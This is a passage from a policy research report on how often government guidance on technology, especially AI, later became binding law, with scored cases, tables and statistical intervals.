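### What the guidelines missed

The guidelines had no separate requirements for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models either. The Parliament and the Council added one later, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

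Makers of these models must now document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

This chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model makers since August 2026. The duties that the 2019 experts did not foresee therefore took effect at least two years before most of the duties they did foresee.

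### The delay of 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties, and the technical standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament note, and the rest were still in development.

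The standards matter because the Act's duties are very general. A company must make its system accurate and robust, but the Act does not define how accurate is enough. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that legislatures have great difficulty turning legal requirements for AI into technical ones, so almost every government that has tried to regulate AI has relied on outside standards bodies. It also objects that many of the choices these bodies make involve values, which elected governments should settle. (Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) The lack of a usable test has also held up the American standard for self-driving cars, whereas European lawmakers passed the general duty first and left the test for later.

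The amendment also loosened some of the content:

- Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some AI in products out of the high-risk category.
- Most of the rules for AI in machinery will move to separate machinery legislation.
- If a company sells a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design.

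The last point gives companies a reason to launch early. But lawmakers also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. Her criticism supports reading the amendment mainly as a delay, since most of the high-risk duties remain in the law. But no company has yet had to meet them, and a second postponement is possible if the standards are late again.

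### The OECD's definition

The OECD adopted AI principles in May 2019, a month after the EU guidelines, and the G20 group of large economies adopted principles based on them in June. The OECD principles cover much the same ground as the EU's seven requirements. The EU's most direct borrowing from the OECD was the definition of an AI system. The Commission proposed in 2021 to define AI by a list of programming techniques, but lawmakers instead used the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023, almost word for word. Under it, an AI system infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".

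In 2021, Johnson and Bowman doubted that the OECD's principles were specific enough or gave states enough incentive to comply. They also thought a Council of Europe treaty on AI was unlikely now that the EU had proposed a regulation. But the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, so it resembles the loose framework agreements whose weaknesses Johnson and Bowman had described.

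### American federal guidance

In October 2022 the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt similar safeguards when they used AI in decisions about people's rights. The law only required agencies to publish a plan for following the memorandum, however, so it counts here as non-binding guidance. The *Blueprint* lapsed with the Biden administration in January 2025, much as the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had with the Obama administration.

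The administration also sought promises from companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased models from theft, and help users recognize AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

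Part of that regulation came quickly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Commerce Department had begun using this power by January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports.

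Sharing test results with the government had been compulsory for about a year when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The department never finalized the regulation. Like the two proposals on self-driving cars, the rule came too late in a presidential term to survive a change of administration.

The AI Risk Management Framework lasted longer. NIST, which also produced the Cybersecurity Framework, published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Federal law does not require any company to use it.

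Some states gave NIST's AI framework legal weight, as several had with its Cybersecurity Framework. A 2024 Colorado law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending offered a defense to companies that followed the AI framework. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 and drops the risk-management programs, along with their reference to NIST. Texas still offers a similar defense. Its law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation and otherwise follows NIST's supplement on generative AI.

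### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when an AI model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. It linked levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards the company would need before going further. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI released a framework in December.

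In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies repeated the White House promises of 2023 almost word for word and added a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Most signatories met that deadline, some of them narrowly.

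Meanwhile, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and made them liable for some failures to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended focusing on transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

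| Subject | Promised at Seoul, 2024 | Required by SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one "focused on severe risks" | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and review it every year |
| Danger thresholds | Set the level at which a risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company sets and checks its thresholds |
| When safeguards fall short | Do not develop or deploy the model "at all" | No equivalent |
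| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| Changes to the framework | Keep it up to date | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days |
| Accidents | No deadline for reporting | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

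The later rules closely match the early guidance on documents and procedures, but they leave out the promise to stop development. Under California's SB 53, a company that includes such a promise in its framework must keep it, but the company can also delete the promise and publish its reasons. California law did not prevent Anthropic from revising its policy in February 2026 to remove its commitment to pause development of a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

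SB 53 works a little like American privacy law, where regulators hold companies to what they have published, except that a large AI developer cannot avoid the duty by publishing nothing.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

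This guidance became law quickly partly because the companies had already written the documents, so a legal duty required little more of them. It also helped that Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed and that the vetoed bill had made a disclosure law look moderate. Both legislatures enacted the parts of the promise that companies were already carrying out and left out the part that could have stopped a product launch.

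Of the two countries that hosted the Seoul summit, South Korea has passed a related law, while Britain has left the commitments voluntary. South Korea's AI Basic Act, adopted in December 2024, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but does not require them to publish a framework. The EU's Council gave the AI Act its final approval on the day the companies signed in Seoul, so the commitments cannot have predicted that law.

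### Canada and China

Canada's government published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. Companies that signed agreed to assess risks, test for bias, label AI-generated content and keep humans monitoring their systems. The code was meant as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a 2022 bill that would also have replaced Canada's privacy law for companies. The whole bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill, in contrast to the negotiations behind the 1996 privacy code.

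China moved from guidance to binding rules faster and with few changes. In August 2023 a national standards committee published a guide on labeling AI-generated content. It recommended visible notices for users and hidden marks that identify the service provider. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and three other agencies issued binding measures that took effect in September 2025. AI services must add visible labels and put hidden ones in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. The agencies encourage but do not require watermarks embedded in the content. A compulsory national standard sets the details, including the minimum size of lettering on a picture.

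### Scores

| Document | Jurisdiction | Score | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | European Union | Partly codified, rolled back | 5 years | AI Act, 2024; high-risk duties delayed in 2026 |
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | European Union | Partly codified, rolled back | 5 years | The same Act |
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | United States | Persisted | – | No general federal law |
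| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022 | United States | Dropped | – | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| NIST AI framework, 2023 | United States | Persisted | – | Still voluntary under federal law |
| White House company commitments, 2023 | United States | Partly codified, rolled back | Under 1 year | Compulsory reports on safety tests, ended in 2025 |
| Canadian generative AI code, 2023 | Canada | Persisted | – | The bill that was to replace it lapsed |
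| Chinese labeling guide, 2023 | China | Codified | 2 years | The 2025 measures |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | United States | Persisted | – | Only state laws carry them |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | United Kingdom | Persisted | – | No binding rule |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | South Korea | Partly codified | Under 1 year | AI Basic Act, 2024 |

The 2023 executive order and the proposed reporting regulation have no scores, since neither was guidance.

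The rule about state laws affects this score more than it affects any other. If California had its own row, the Seoul commitments would score "partly codified" with a lag of about 16 months. The score would be partial because SB 53 covers only the largest developers and leaves out the promise to stop. Many of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so the federal score of "persisted" badly understates what those companies must now do.

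The score for the White House commitments is generous, because the compulsory reports matched only part of two of the eight promises. The Chinese guide's score is also open to objection, because regulations in force since January 2023 already required many AI services to mark their output, and the guide partly explained that duty. It scores "codified" because the specific methods it recommended, including hidden labels naming the provider, became compulsory only in 2025. The two EU rows count as a single result because they rest on one Act.

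## How often guidance became law: the count

The seven fields include 60 scored documents. Governments later wrote the main content of 20 into binding rules, and part of the content of another 17, so 62% became law at least in part. That rate is probably too high for guidance in general, because the sample leans toward fields where binding rules followed.

### The scores

The table collects the scores from every field, with lags in whole years.

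| Field | Document | Jurisdiction | Year | Score | Lag | Rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Policy statement | US | 2013 | Dropped | – | – |
| Cars | *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* | US | 2016 | Partly codified | 5 | Yes |
| Cars | *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* | US | 2017 | Partly codified | 4 | Yes |
| Cars | Third version | US | 2018 | Partly codified | 3 | No |
| Cars | Fourth version | US | 2020 | Dropped | – | – |
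| Cars | National strategy | US | 2026 | Persisted | – | – |
| Cars | Automatic braking pledge | US | 2016 | Codified | 8 | No |
| Cars | Testing code | UK | 2015 | Persisted | – | – |
| Cars | Ethics report | Germany | 2017 | Codified | 4 | No |
| Medical | Draft software policy | US | 1989 | Dropped | – | – |
| Medical | Mobile apps | US | 2013 | Codified | 3 | No |
| Medical | Cybersecurity, new devices | US | 2014 | Codified | 8 | No |
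| Medical | Laboratory tests draft | US | 2014 | Codified | 10 | Yes |
| Medical | Cybersecurity, devices on sale | US | 2016 | Partly codified | 6 | No |
| Medical | Clinical evaluation | US | 2017 | Dropped | – | – |
| Medical | Precertification pilot | US | 2017 | Dropped | – | – |
| Medical | Learning algorithms paper | US | 2019 | Partly codified | 3 | No |
| Medical | Software guidelines | EU | 2012 | Partly codified | 5 | Yes |
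| Data | HEW report | US | 1973 | Partly codified | 1 | No |
| Data | Council of Europe resolutions | France | 1973 | Codified | 4 | No |
| Data | Council of Europe resolutions | UK | 1973 | Codified | 11 | No |
| Data | OECD privacy guidelines | EU | 1980 | Codified | 15 | No |
| Data | OECD privacy guidelines | Canada | 1980 | Codified | 20 | No |
| Data | OECD privacy guidelines | Australia | 1980 | Codified | 20 | No |
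| Data | OECD privacy guidelines | US | 1980 | Partly codified | 4 | No |
| Data | Commission recommendation | EU | 1981 | Codified | 14 | No |
| Data | Model Code | Canada | 1996 | Codified | 4 | No |
| Data | FTC online practices | US | 1998 | Partly codified | <1 | No |
| Data | Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | US | 2012 | Dropped | – | – |
| Drones | Model aircraft circular | US | 1981 | Codified | 37 | No |
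| Drones | Policy notice | US | 2007 | Reversed | – | – |
| Drones | Risk categories | EU | 2015 | Codified | 4 | Yes |
| Drones | Privacy practices | US | 2016 | Persisted | – | – |
| Cyber | Grid reliability standards | US | 1968 | Codified | 39 | No |
| Cyber | Grid cybersecurity standard | US | 2003 | Codified | 4 | No |
| Cyber | Communication on cyberattacks | EU | 2009 | Codified | 7 | No |
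| Cyber | Pipeline guidelines | US | 2011 | Partly codified | 10 | No |
| Cyber | Pipeline guidelines | US | 2018 | Partly codified | 3 | No |
| Cyber | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | US | 2014 | Partly codified | 3 | No |
| Cyber | Home device code | UK | 2018 | Partly codified | 5 | No |
| Cyber | Business device principles | UK | 2025 | Persisted | – | – |
| Genetic | NIH guidelines | US | 1976 | Persisted | – | – |
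| Genetic | Working party report | UK | 1976 | Codified | 2 | No |
| Genetic | Council recommendation | EU | 1982 | Codified | 8 | No |
| Genetic | DNA screening guidance | US | 2010 | Persisted | – | – |
| Genetic | DNA screening guidance | US | 2023 | Persisted | – | – |
| Genetic | DNA screening framework | US | 2024 | Persisted | – | – |
| Genetic | DNA screening guidance | UK | 2024 | Persisted | – | – |
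| Genetic | DNA screening policy | US | 2026 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | Ethics guidelines | EU | 2019 | Partly codified | 5 | Yes |
| AI | OECD AI principles | EU | 2019 | Partly codified | 5 | Yes |
| AI | OECD AI principles | US | 2019 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | US | 2022 | Dropped | – | – |
| AI | NIST AI framework | US | 2023 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | White House commitments | US | 2023 | Partly codified | <1 | Yes |
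| AI | Generative AI code | Canada | 2023 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | Labeling guide | China | 2023 | Codified | 2 | No |
| AI | Seoul commitments | US | 2024 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | Seoul commitments | UK | 2024 | Persisted | – | – |
| AI | Seoul commitments | South Korea | 2024 | Partly codified | <1 | No |

### The share in each score

| Score | Documents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
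| Codified | 20 | 33% | 23% to 46% |
| Partly codified | 17 | 28% | 19% to 41% |
| Persisted | 15 | 25% | 16% to 37% |
| Dropped | 7 | 12% | 6% to 22% |
| Reversed | 1 | 2% | 0.3% to 9% |
| Codified or partly codified | 37 | 62% | 49% to 73% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which copes well with small samples and with shares near zero. (The simpler textbook formula would give the "reversed" score a lower limit below zero.) For a share *p* of *n* documents, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

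- middle of the interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half its width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For "codified", *p* is 20/60, or 0.333. The middle of the interval is (0.333 + 0.032) ÷ 1.064 = 0.343. Half its width is 1.96 × √(0.00370 + 0.00027) ÷ 1.064 = 0.116, so the interval runs from 0.227 to 0.459.

The formula for these intervals assumes that the 60 documents are independent, random draws. They are neither, so the intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty.

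### How long it took

Fourteen documents date from 2022 or later and have not yet had five years to become law. The five-year figures below leave out all 14, including three that are already binding, because counting only those three would inflate the rate. The ten-year figures use only documents from 2016 or earlier.

| Period | Documents old enough | Codified or partly codified | Codified |
|---|---|---|---|
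| Within 5 years | 46 | 20, or 43% (30% to 58%) | 7, or 15% (8% to 28%) |
| Within 10 years | 34 | 19, or 56% (39% to 71%) | 11, or 32% (19% to 49%) |

Counting lags in whole years slightly raises the five-year figure. Of the 20 rules it includes, three arrived a few months after the fifth anniversary. These are the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, which is counted twice. Without them, the share is 17 of 46, or 37%.

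Among the 37 documents that became law, the median lag is five years. It is eight years for codified documents and four for partly codified ones. These medians make the process look faster than it is because they exclude guidance that never became law or hasn't yet. The 34 older documents give a fairer picture. Twelve had become law at least in part after five years, 17 (half) after eight, and 26 eventually, seven of them after more than ten years.

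### How many of the rules lasted

Eight of the 37 documents are marked "rolled back", but some rules are counted under two documents. Counting each rule once leaves 31, and governments or courts rolled back six of them, or 19% (9% to 36%). If NHTSA adopts its proposed delay of the automatic braking standard, the number rolled back will rise to seven.

Only two of the six rules disappeared, the ones on laboratory tests and on AI companies' safety reports. The other four remain in a narrower or delayed form.

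Six of the 19 rules adopted in 2015 or later have the mark, all of them from 2017 or later, compared with none of the 12 adopted before 2015. Rules may have become less stable, but small delays and amendments from the 1980s are also harder to find than those from 2025.

### Other ways of counting

| Method | Codified or partly codified | Codified |
|---|---|---|
| Every document | 37 of 60, or 62% (49% to 73%) | 20 of 60, or 33% (23% to 46%) |
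| Linked documents merged | 31 of 51, or 61% (47% to 73%) | 18 of 51, or 35% (24% to 49%) |
| Loose entries removed | 31 of 54, or 57% (44% to 70%) | 16 of 54, or 30% (19% to 43%) |
| Average of the seven fields | 60% | 34% |
| Earliest document in each field | 4 of 7, or 57% (25% to 84%) | 2 of 7, or 29% (8% to 64%) |

The merged count treats documents that led to the same rule as one result, and does the same for the four successive American documents on DNA screening. Six loose entries barely fit the definition of guidance, such as the power industry's own standards and the 1973 HEW report, which openly asked for a law. All six became law, so including them raises the rate. A strict reader would also say that the first two car policies and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework never became law, which lowers the share to 28 of 54, or 52%.

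The last two rows give each field the same weight. The shares behind the average range from 25% for genetic engineering to 91% for data protection. Taking only the earliest document in each field gives a similar share, but the interval is too wide to rule out much. The number of fields, seven, is arguably a more appropriate sample size than the number of documents, because documents in one field share agencies, statutes and political fights.

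Counting "partly codified" as a miss changes the result much more than any of these adjustments, cutting the share from about three-fifths to one-third. The higher figure is more useful to a company that wants to know whether some law will cover its subject, and the lower one to a company that plans to treat the whole document as a draft of the law.

### Why the rate is probably too high

A list of well-known cases will contain too many technologies that produced a law, a lawsuit or a scandal, because people remember them. Nanotechnology, for example, is not among the seven cases. Marchant recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that some participants in discussions 15 years earlier had insisted that only binding law could govern it. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

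The same bias affects the choice of documents and countries within a field. The table's French and British rows for the Council of Europe's data protection resolutions are both marked "codified". But only six of about 20 members legislated within six years of the first resolution, so a table with a row for every member would have shown much slower progress.

Historians and lawyers also write more about guidance that led to binding rules. An agency notice that staff forgot leaves few records, so it is likely to be missing from the table.

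### A fair test of prediction

Even a random sample of guidance would show only how often law followed. Showing that guidance predicts law would also require knowing how often law appears without earlier guidance.

| | Binding rule within ten years | No binding rule within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Government issued guidance | 19 | 15 |
| Government issued no guidance | Unknown | Unknown |

The top row comes from the 34 older documents. If governments also passed rules on 56% of comparable subjects where they had issued no guidance, then guidance would not help predict rules. If they passed rules on only 20% of those subjects, guidance would be a strong predictor.

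Guidance could even be a sign that binding rules are less likely, if governments use it for subjects on which they cannot or will not bind and legislate at once on urgent ones. Some entries for the bottom left cell, law without earlier guidance, are easy to find, such as Sweden's data law and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which the 2019 guidelines had not covered. The bottom right cell is hard to fill because it consists of subjects on which nothing happened.

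A researcher could get around this by fixing the list of subjects before looking at the outcomes, for example by using every technology that a parliament's research office had flagged as a concern in a given year. The researcher would then record, for each subject and country, whether the government issued guidance within three years and whether a binding rule followed within ten. The study would need about 150 subjects in each row to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 56% and 40%.

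### Product safety standards

Larger collections avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, but none tracks whether individual documents became law. The oldest is a running count by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods such as toys, cribs and power tools. From 1990 to 2007 the agency helped develop 390 voluntary standards and issued 38 mandatory rules, according to its *2008 Performance Budget* (2008). Mandatory rules made up 9% of the total.

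The balance shifted toward voluntary standards over time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *2003 Annual Performance Report* (2004) lists 249 voluntary standards and 35 mandatory rules since 1990. Comparing these totals with the later count implies about 141 new voluntary standards but only three new mandatory rules in the following four years.

The 9% figure is not the rate at which voluntary standards become law, since many of the 38 rules may cover products that never had a voluntary standard. Voluntary standards are also not guidance in the sense used for the 60 documents, because private organizations write them and the agency's staff offer advice and data but cannot vote.

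Since 1981 the law has also required the agency to rely on a voluntary standard if the standard deals adequately with the hazard and most companies are likely to comply. This requirement partly explains the low share.

Congress can also override the pattern. After a surge of recalls in 2007 and 2008, especially of children's products, it passed a law in August 2008 that made the voluntary standards for toys, all-terrain vehicles and durable goods for infants and toddlers mandatory. A forecaster who relied on the agency's count in early 2008 would have missed this change. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that about 200 products had mandatory standards by 2012.

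GAO also found that some products have both mandatory and voluntary standards. Bicycle brakes and frames must meet a mandatory standard, for example, while the standard for serial numbers is voluntary. This looks like partial codification, as the term is used here.

### Collections of soft law

*Ever more soft law?* uses an EU dataset of 5,175 acts. Non-binding acts outnumber binding ones, and the ratio stayed fairly stable from 2004 to 2019.

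We can learn little from a stable ratio of guidance to binding law about how often guidance becomes law. If the EU issued 100 recommendations and 50 regulations every year, the ratio would be the same whether every regulation grew out of an earlier recommendation or none did. Much of the dataset also consists of opinions and acts by EU agencies, which often apply existing law. The dataset does show that governments routinely issue guidance, so the few EU documents among the 60 are a tiny and unusually prominent part of the total.

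In *Legislating softly*, Zhelyazkova, Haverland and Joosen (2023) used another dataset, covering EU instruments from 1967 to 2019, to study how disagreement among member states affects the share of soft law. They found that disagreement generally raises the share but that, in policy areas with a record of poor compliance, past disagreement leads legislators to lower it. This is indirect evidence that legislators sometimes choose binding law where soft law might have been expected, but it concerns whole policy areas and cannot show what happened to any one recommendation.

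The most promising collection for AI is an Arizona State University database of 634 soft-law programs on AI published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% date from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector created 36% of them, or roughly 230, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, written by two of the people behind the database. Of the programs, 54% are recommendations or strategies, 25% are principles, and under 3% are certification or voluntary programs (*Soft law 2.0*). Only about 30% publicly mention any means of enforcing or implementing them.

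The database stops in 2019, before most of these programs had time to become law, so it can't show how often they did. It is useful because the researchers listed the programs before anyone knew the outcomes. By the end of 2026, every program was nearly seven years old or older. Checking a random sample of 100 public-sector entries would now give the share that became law to within about 10 percentage points. That share would probably be well below the 62% found here, since many of the programs are national strategies or broad principles that contain little a statute could adopt.

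In environmental policy, Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* reviewed three private schemes (an international standard for environmental management, certification of sustainable forests, and the LEED ratings for green buildings). Participation in all three was modest. Only about 11% of the world's forests, for example, had some form of certification. The environmental effects also seemed small. Coglianese chose these schemes because they are among the most established and best studied, and warns that they are not a representative sample.

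The review is mainly about whether soft law works, not whether it becomes law, but LEED did acquire some official force. Its first version appeared in 1998, and in 2003 the agency that manages US government buildings began requiring certification for new federal projects. LEED remained voluntary for private builders, and no comprehensive federal rules for buildings followed. If it were a government document, it would score "partly codified" at most.

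### Formal proposals

Guidance is an earlier but vaguer sign of future law than a formal proposal, and its success rate is harder to measure.

Most European Commission proposals are adopted. *Construction of Machine-Readable CELEX Data*, which describes a dataset built from the EU's legal database, counts 12,484 Commission proposals from 1984 to early 2003, of which 8,891 (71%) list an adopted act. Among proposals for binding acts, the share was 8,764 of 11,974 (73%). The true rate could be slightly higher, because some late proposals passed after the data ended, or slightly lower, because a proposal that produced several acts counts several times.

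The Commission can hold back proposals that it expects governments to reject, and the count excludes these. The high rate therefore does not mean that the Commission can get whatever it wants.

Successful proposals also move fairly quickly. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025), in *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, found that 968 proposals concluded between 2010 and 2021 took an average of 586 days from proposal to signature. Directives averaged 759 days. These averages leave out unfinished proposals, so they have the same weakness as the median lag for guidance. Still, the gap between 586 days and the five-year median suggests that much of the wait comes before anyone proposes a law. The EU's AI guidelines appeared two years before the Commission's proposal, which then took just over three years to pass, about twice the average.

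Most bills in Congress fail. According to yearly counts in Manning's *Congressional Statistics* (2005), members introduced 81,708 bills and joint resolutions from 1985 to 2002, and 4,926 (6%) became law. The share was 3% in 1973 and 1974, partly because House rules limited how many members could sponsor a bill, which encouraged them to file identical copies. Few bills pass even one chamber. In 2015 and 2016, 6,634 bills were introduced in the House, and it passed 896 (Brookings, 2017).

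The American rate tracks bills, and an idea can become law even when a bill proposing it fails. A member can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass, and several bills may compete to solve one problem. Congress also often enacts a provision by adding it to a larger bill, as it did with automatic braking, medical device cybersecurity and drone registration. A count of bills would record each larger bill as one success, however many earlier proposals it absorbed.

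## What separates the guidance that became law from the rest

Two common accounts of how guidance affects the chances of a later law make opposite predictions. In the first-draft account, guidance makes a law more likely because regulators learn from the voluntary period which requirements work, companies adapt, and those that have paid to comply want their competitors bound as well. In the substitute account, guidance makes a law look unnecessary, and companies or officials may offer it for that reason. The scored cases give some support to both accounts, because guidance sometimes delayed a law for years and then supplied its text.

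Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, describe similar relationships between binding and non-binding international norms. Governments can use the two as complements, with a non-binding text leading to a treaty or filling in its details. They can also choose between them to suit the problem, since soft law is easier to negotiate and hard law makes promises more credible. Or they can use them as antagonists, adopting one to undermine the other. Shaffer and Pollack expect governments to use them as complements where powerful states agree, and as antagonists where those states disagree about who should bear the burdens and can take the dispute to different international bodies, as the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified food.

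Antagonism seems to be rare within a single country. Only one of the 60 scored documents was reversed. A legislature can overrule an agency directly, so opponents of a policy gain little by promoting a rival document. The nearest American example of antagonism is Congress's 2012 ban on FAA rules for most drone hobbyists.

### Guidance that delayed a law

Experiments support the substitute account. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs run by companies. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and in a 2017 version of the paper Malhotra and colleagues reported it only when nearly all had joined. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public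 Attitudes, and Private Governance*, offer a plausible competing hypothesis, that public support for a mandate rises after companies adopt a practice.

Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic braking five years after the 2016 pledge, so the pledge at most postponed one, even though covering nearly the whole US market should have made it an ideal substitute. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) also predicts delay, using a mathematical model of a company, the activists who may boycott it, and a regulator. In the model, if the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to forestall public rules, which saves administrative costs but causes delays.

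The delay was much longer for the power grid, where the industry's voluntary standards substituted for a law for 37 years and then became the first draft of the binding standards. The substitution account therefore helps explain when a law arrives, and the drafting account helps explain what it contains.

Critics of American agencies suspect something less innocent, that officials issue guidance to avoid the trouble of rulemaking. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, tested this and found little sign of it. Officials who wanted to dodge rulemaking should issue more guidance when they are about to leave office, when Congress is hostile, or when they are being sued a lot. Raso compared the number of guidance documents with the number of binding rules at five agencies from 1996 to 2006:

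- The ratio peaked at 11.4 documents per rule in a president's third year and fell to 2.3 in the eighth, when officials had the least time left.
- It was 9.4 when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency and 7.0 when one party controlled both, a difference too small to be statistically significant.
- It was slightly lower, not higher, in years with more congressional hearings or more appeals court cases involving the agency.

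Raso also counted guidance that agencies classed as "significant", mostly because of its economic effect or novelty. In August 2008, 15 departments and agencies had 723 such documents in effect, compared with 9,338 significant rules issued since 1993. Raso reports that President George W. Bush's appointees revised only 11.8% of their predecessors' documents, fewer than we would expect if administrations used guidance to make partisan policy. The 103 revisions in Raso's table would be 14% of the 723, but either figure is low. Two-thirds of those revisions were at the Department of Transportation, and many were technical changes to aircraft standards.

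These tests are rough. The data for years seven and eight come from only one presidency, and the comparison with rules compares documents still in force with everything issued over 15 years. The count of significant documents also omits the FDA, one of the heaviest users of guidance. The finding that most guidance outlives a change of government may not apply to a president's flagship documents, since the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* both lapsed with the administrations that issued them.

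Raso's answer concerns agencies' motives, which matter less for predicting later rules than for assigning blame. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, relied on guidance in its early years because it had no time to write rules. Even guidance issued for an honest reason like this can reduce the pressure on a legislature to act.

### Companies that already comply

The first-draft account depends on companies following advice they could ignore. To find out why they do, Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups across eight areas of US regulation in 2016 and 2017. Four pressures came up:

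- A company that needs an agency's approval, for a drug or a permit, has a strong incentive to do whatever the agency seems to want.
- A company that the agency monitors constantly will break some rule sooner or later, and following guidance earns goodwill in advance.
- Compliance officers have professional reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.
- An enforcement case can be expensive even for a company that wins.

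The pressures are mostly weak or absent in some fields, such as the FTC's consumer protection work and workplace safety at smaller firms. Parrillo concludes that they come mainly from how Congress designed each regulatory system, and that agencies are not normally trying to coerce anyone by stealth. Parrillo found interviewees through referrals, and nearly half were experts on either the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency, so the study is better evidence of how the pressures work than of how common they are.

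Companies also complain when an agency lets a competitor depart from guidance, and some ask for the same exception. This is close to the claim in the first-draft account that firms that comply want their rivals bound too.

Compliance with guidance is a poor predictor of whether it becomes law. Carmakers kept fitting automatic brakes, and a standard followed. Most sellers of synthetic DNA screened their orders, and many now want a law, but Congress has not passed one. Few websites followed the privacy practices the FTC recommended in 2000, and the agency's request for a general law failed. High compliance makes a law easier to adopt but also less urgent, so it can raise or lower the chance of one.

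### Crises, failures and levers

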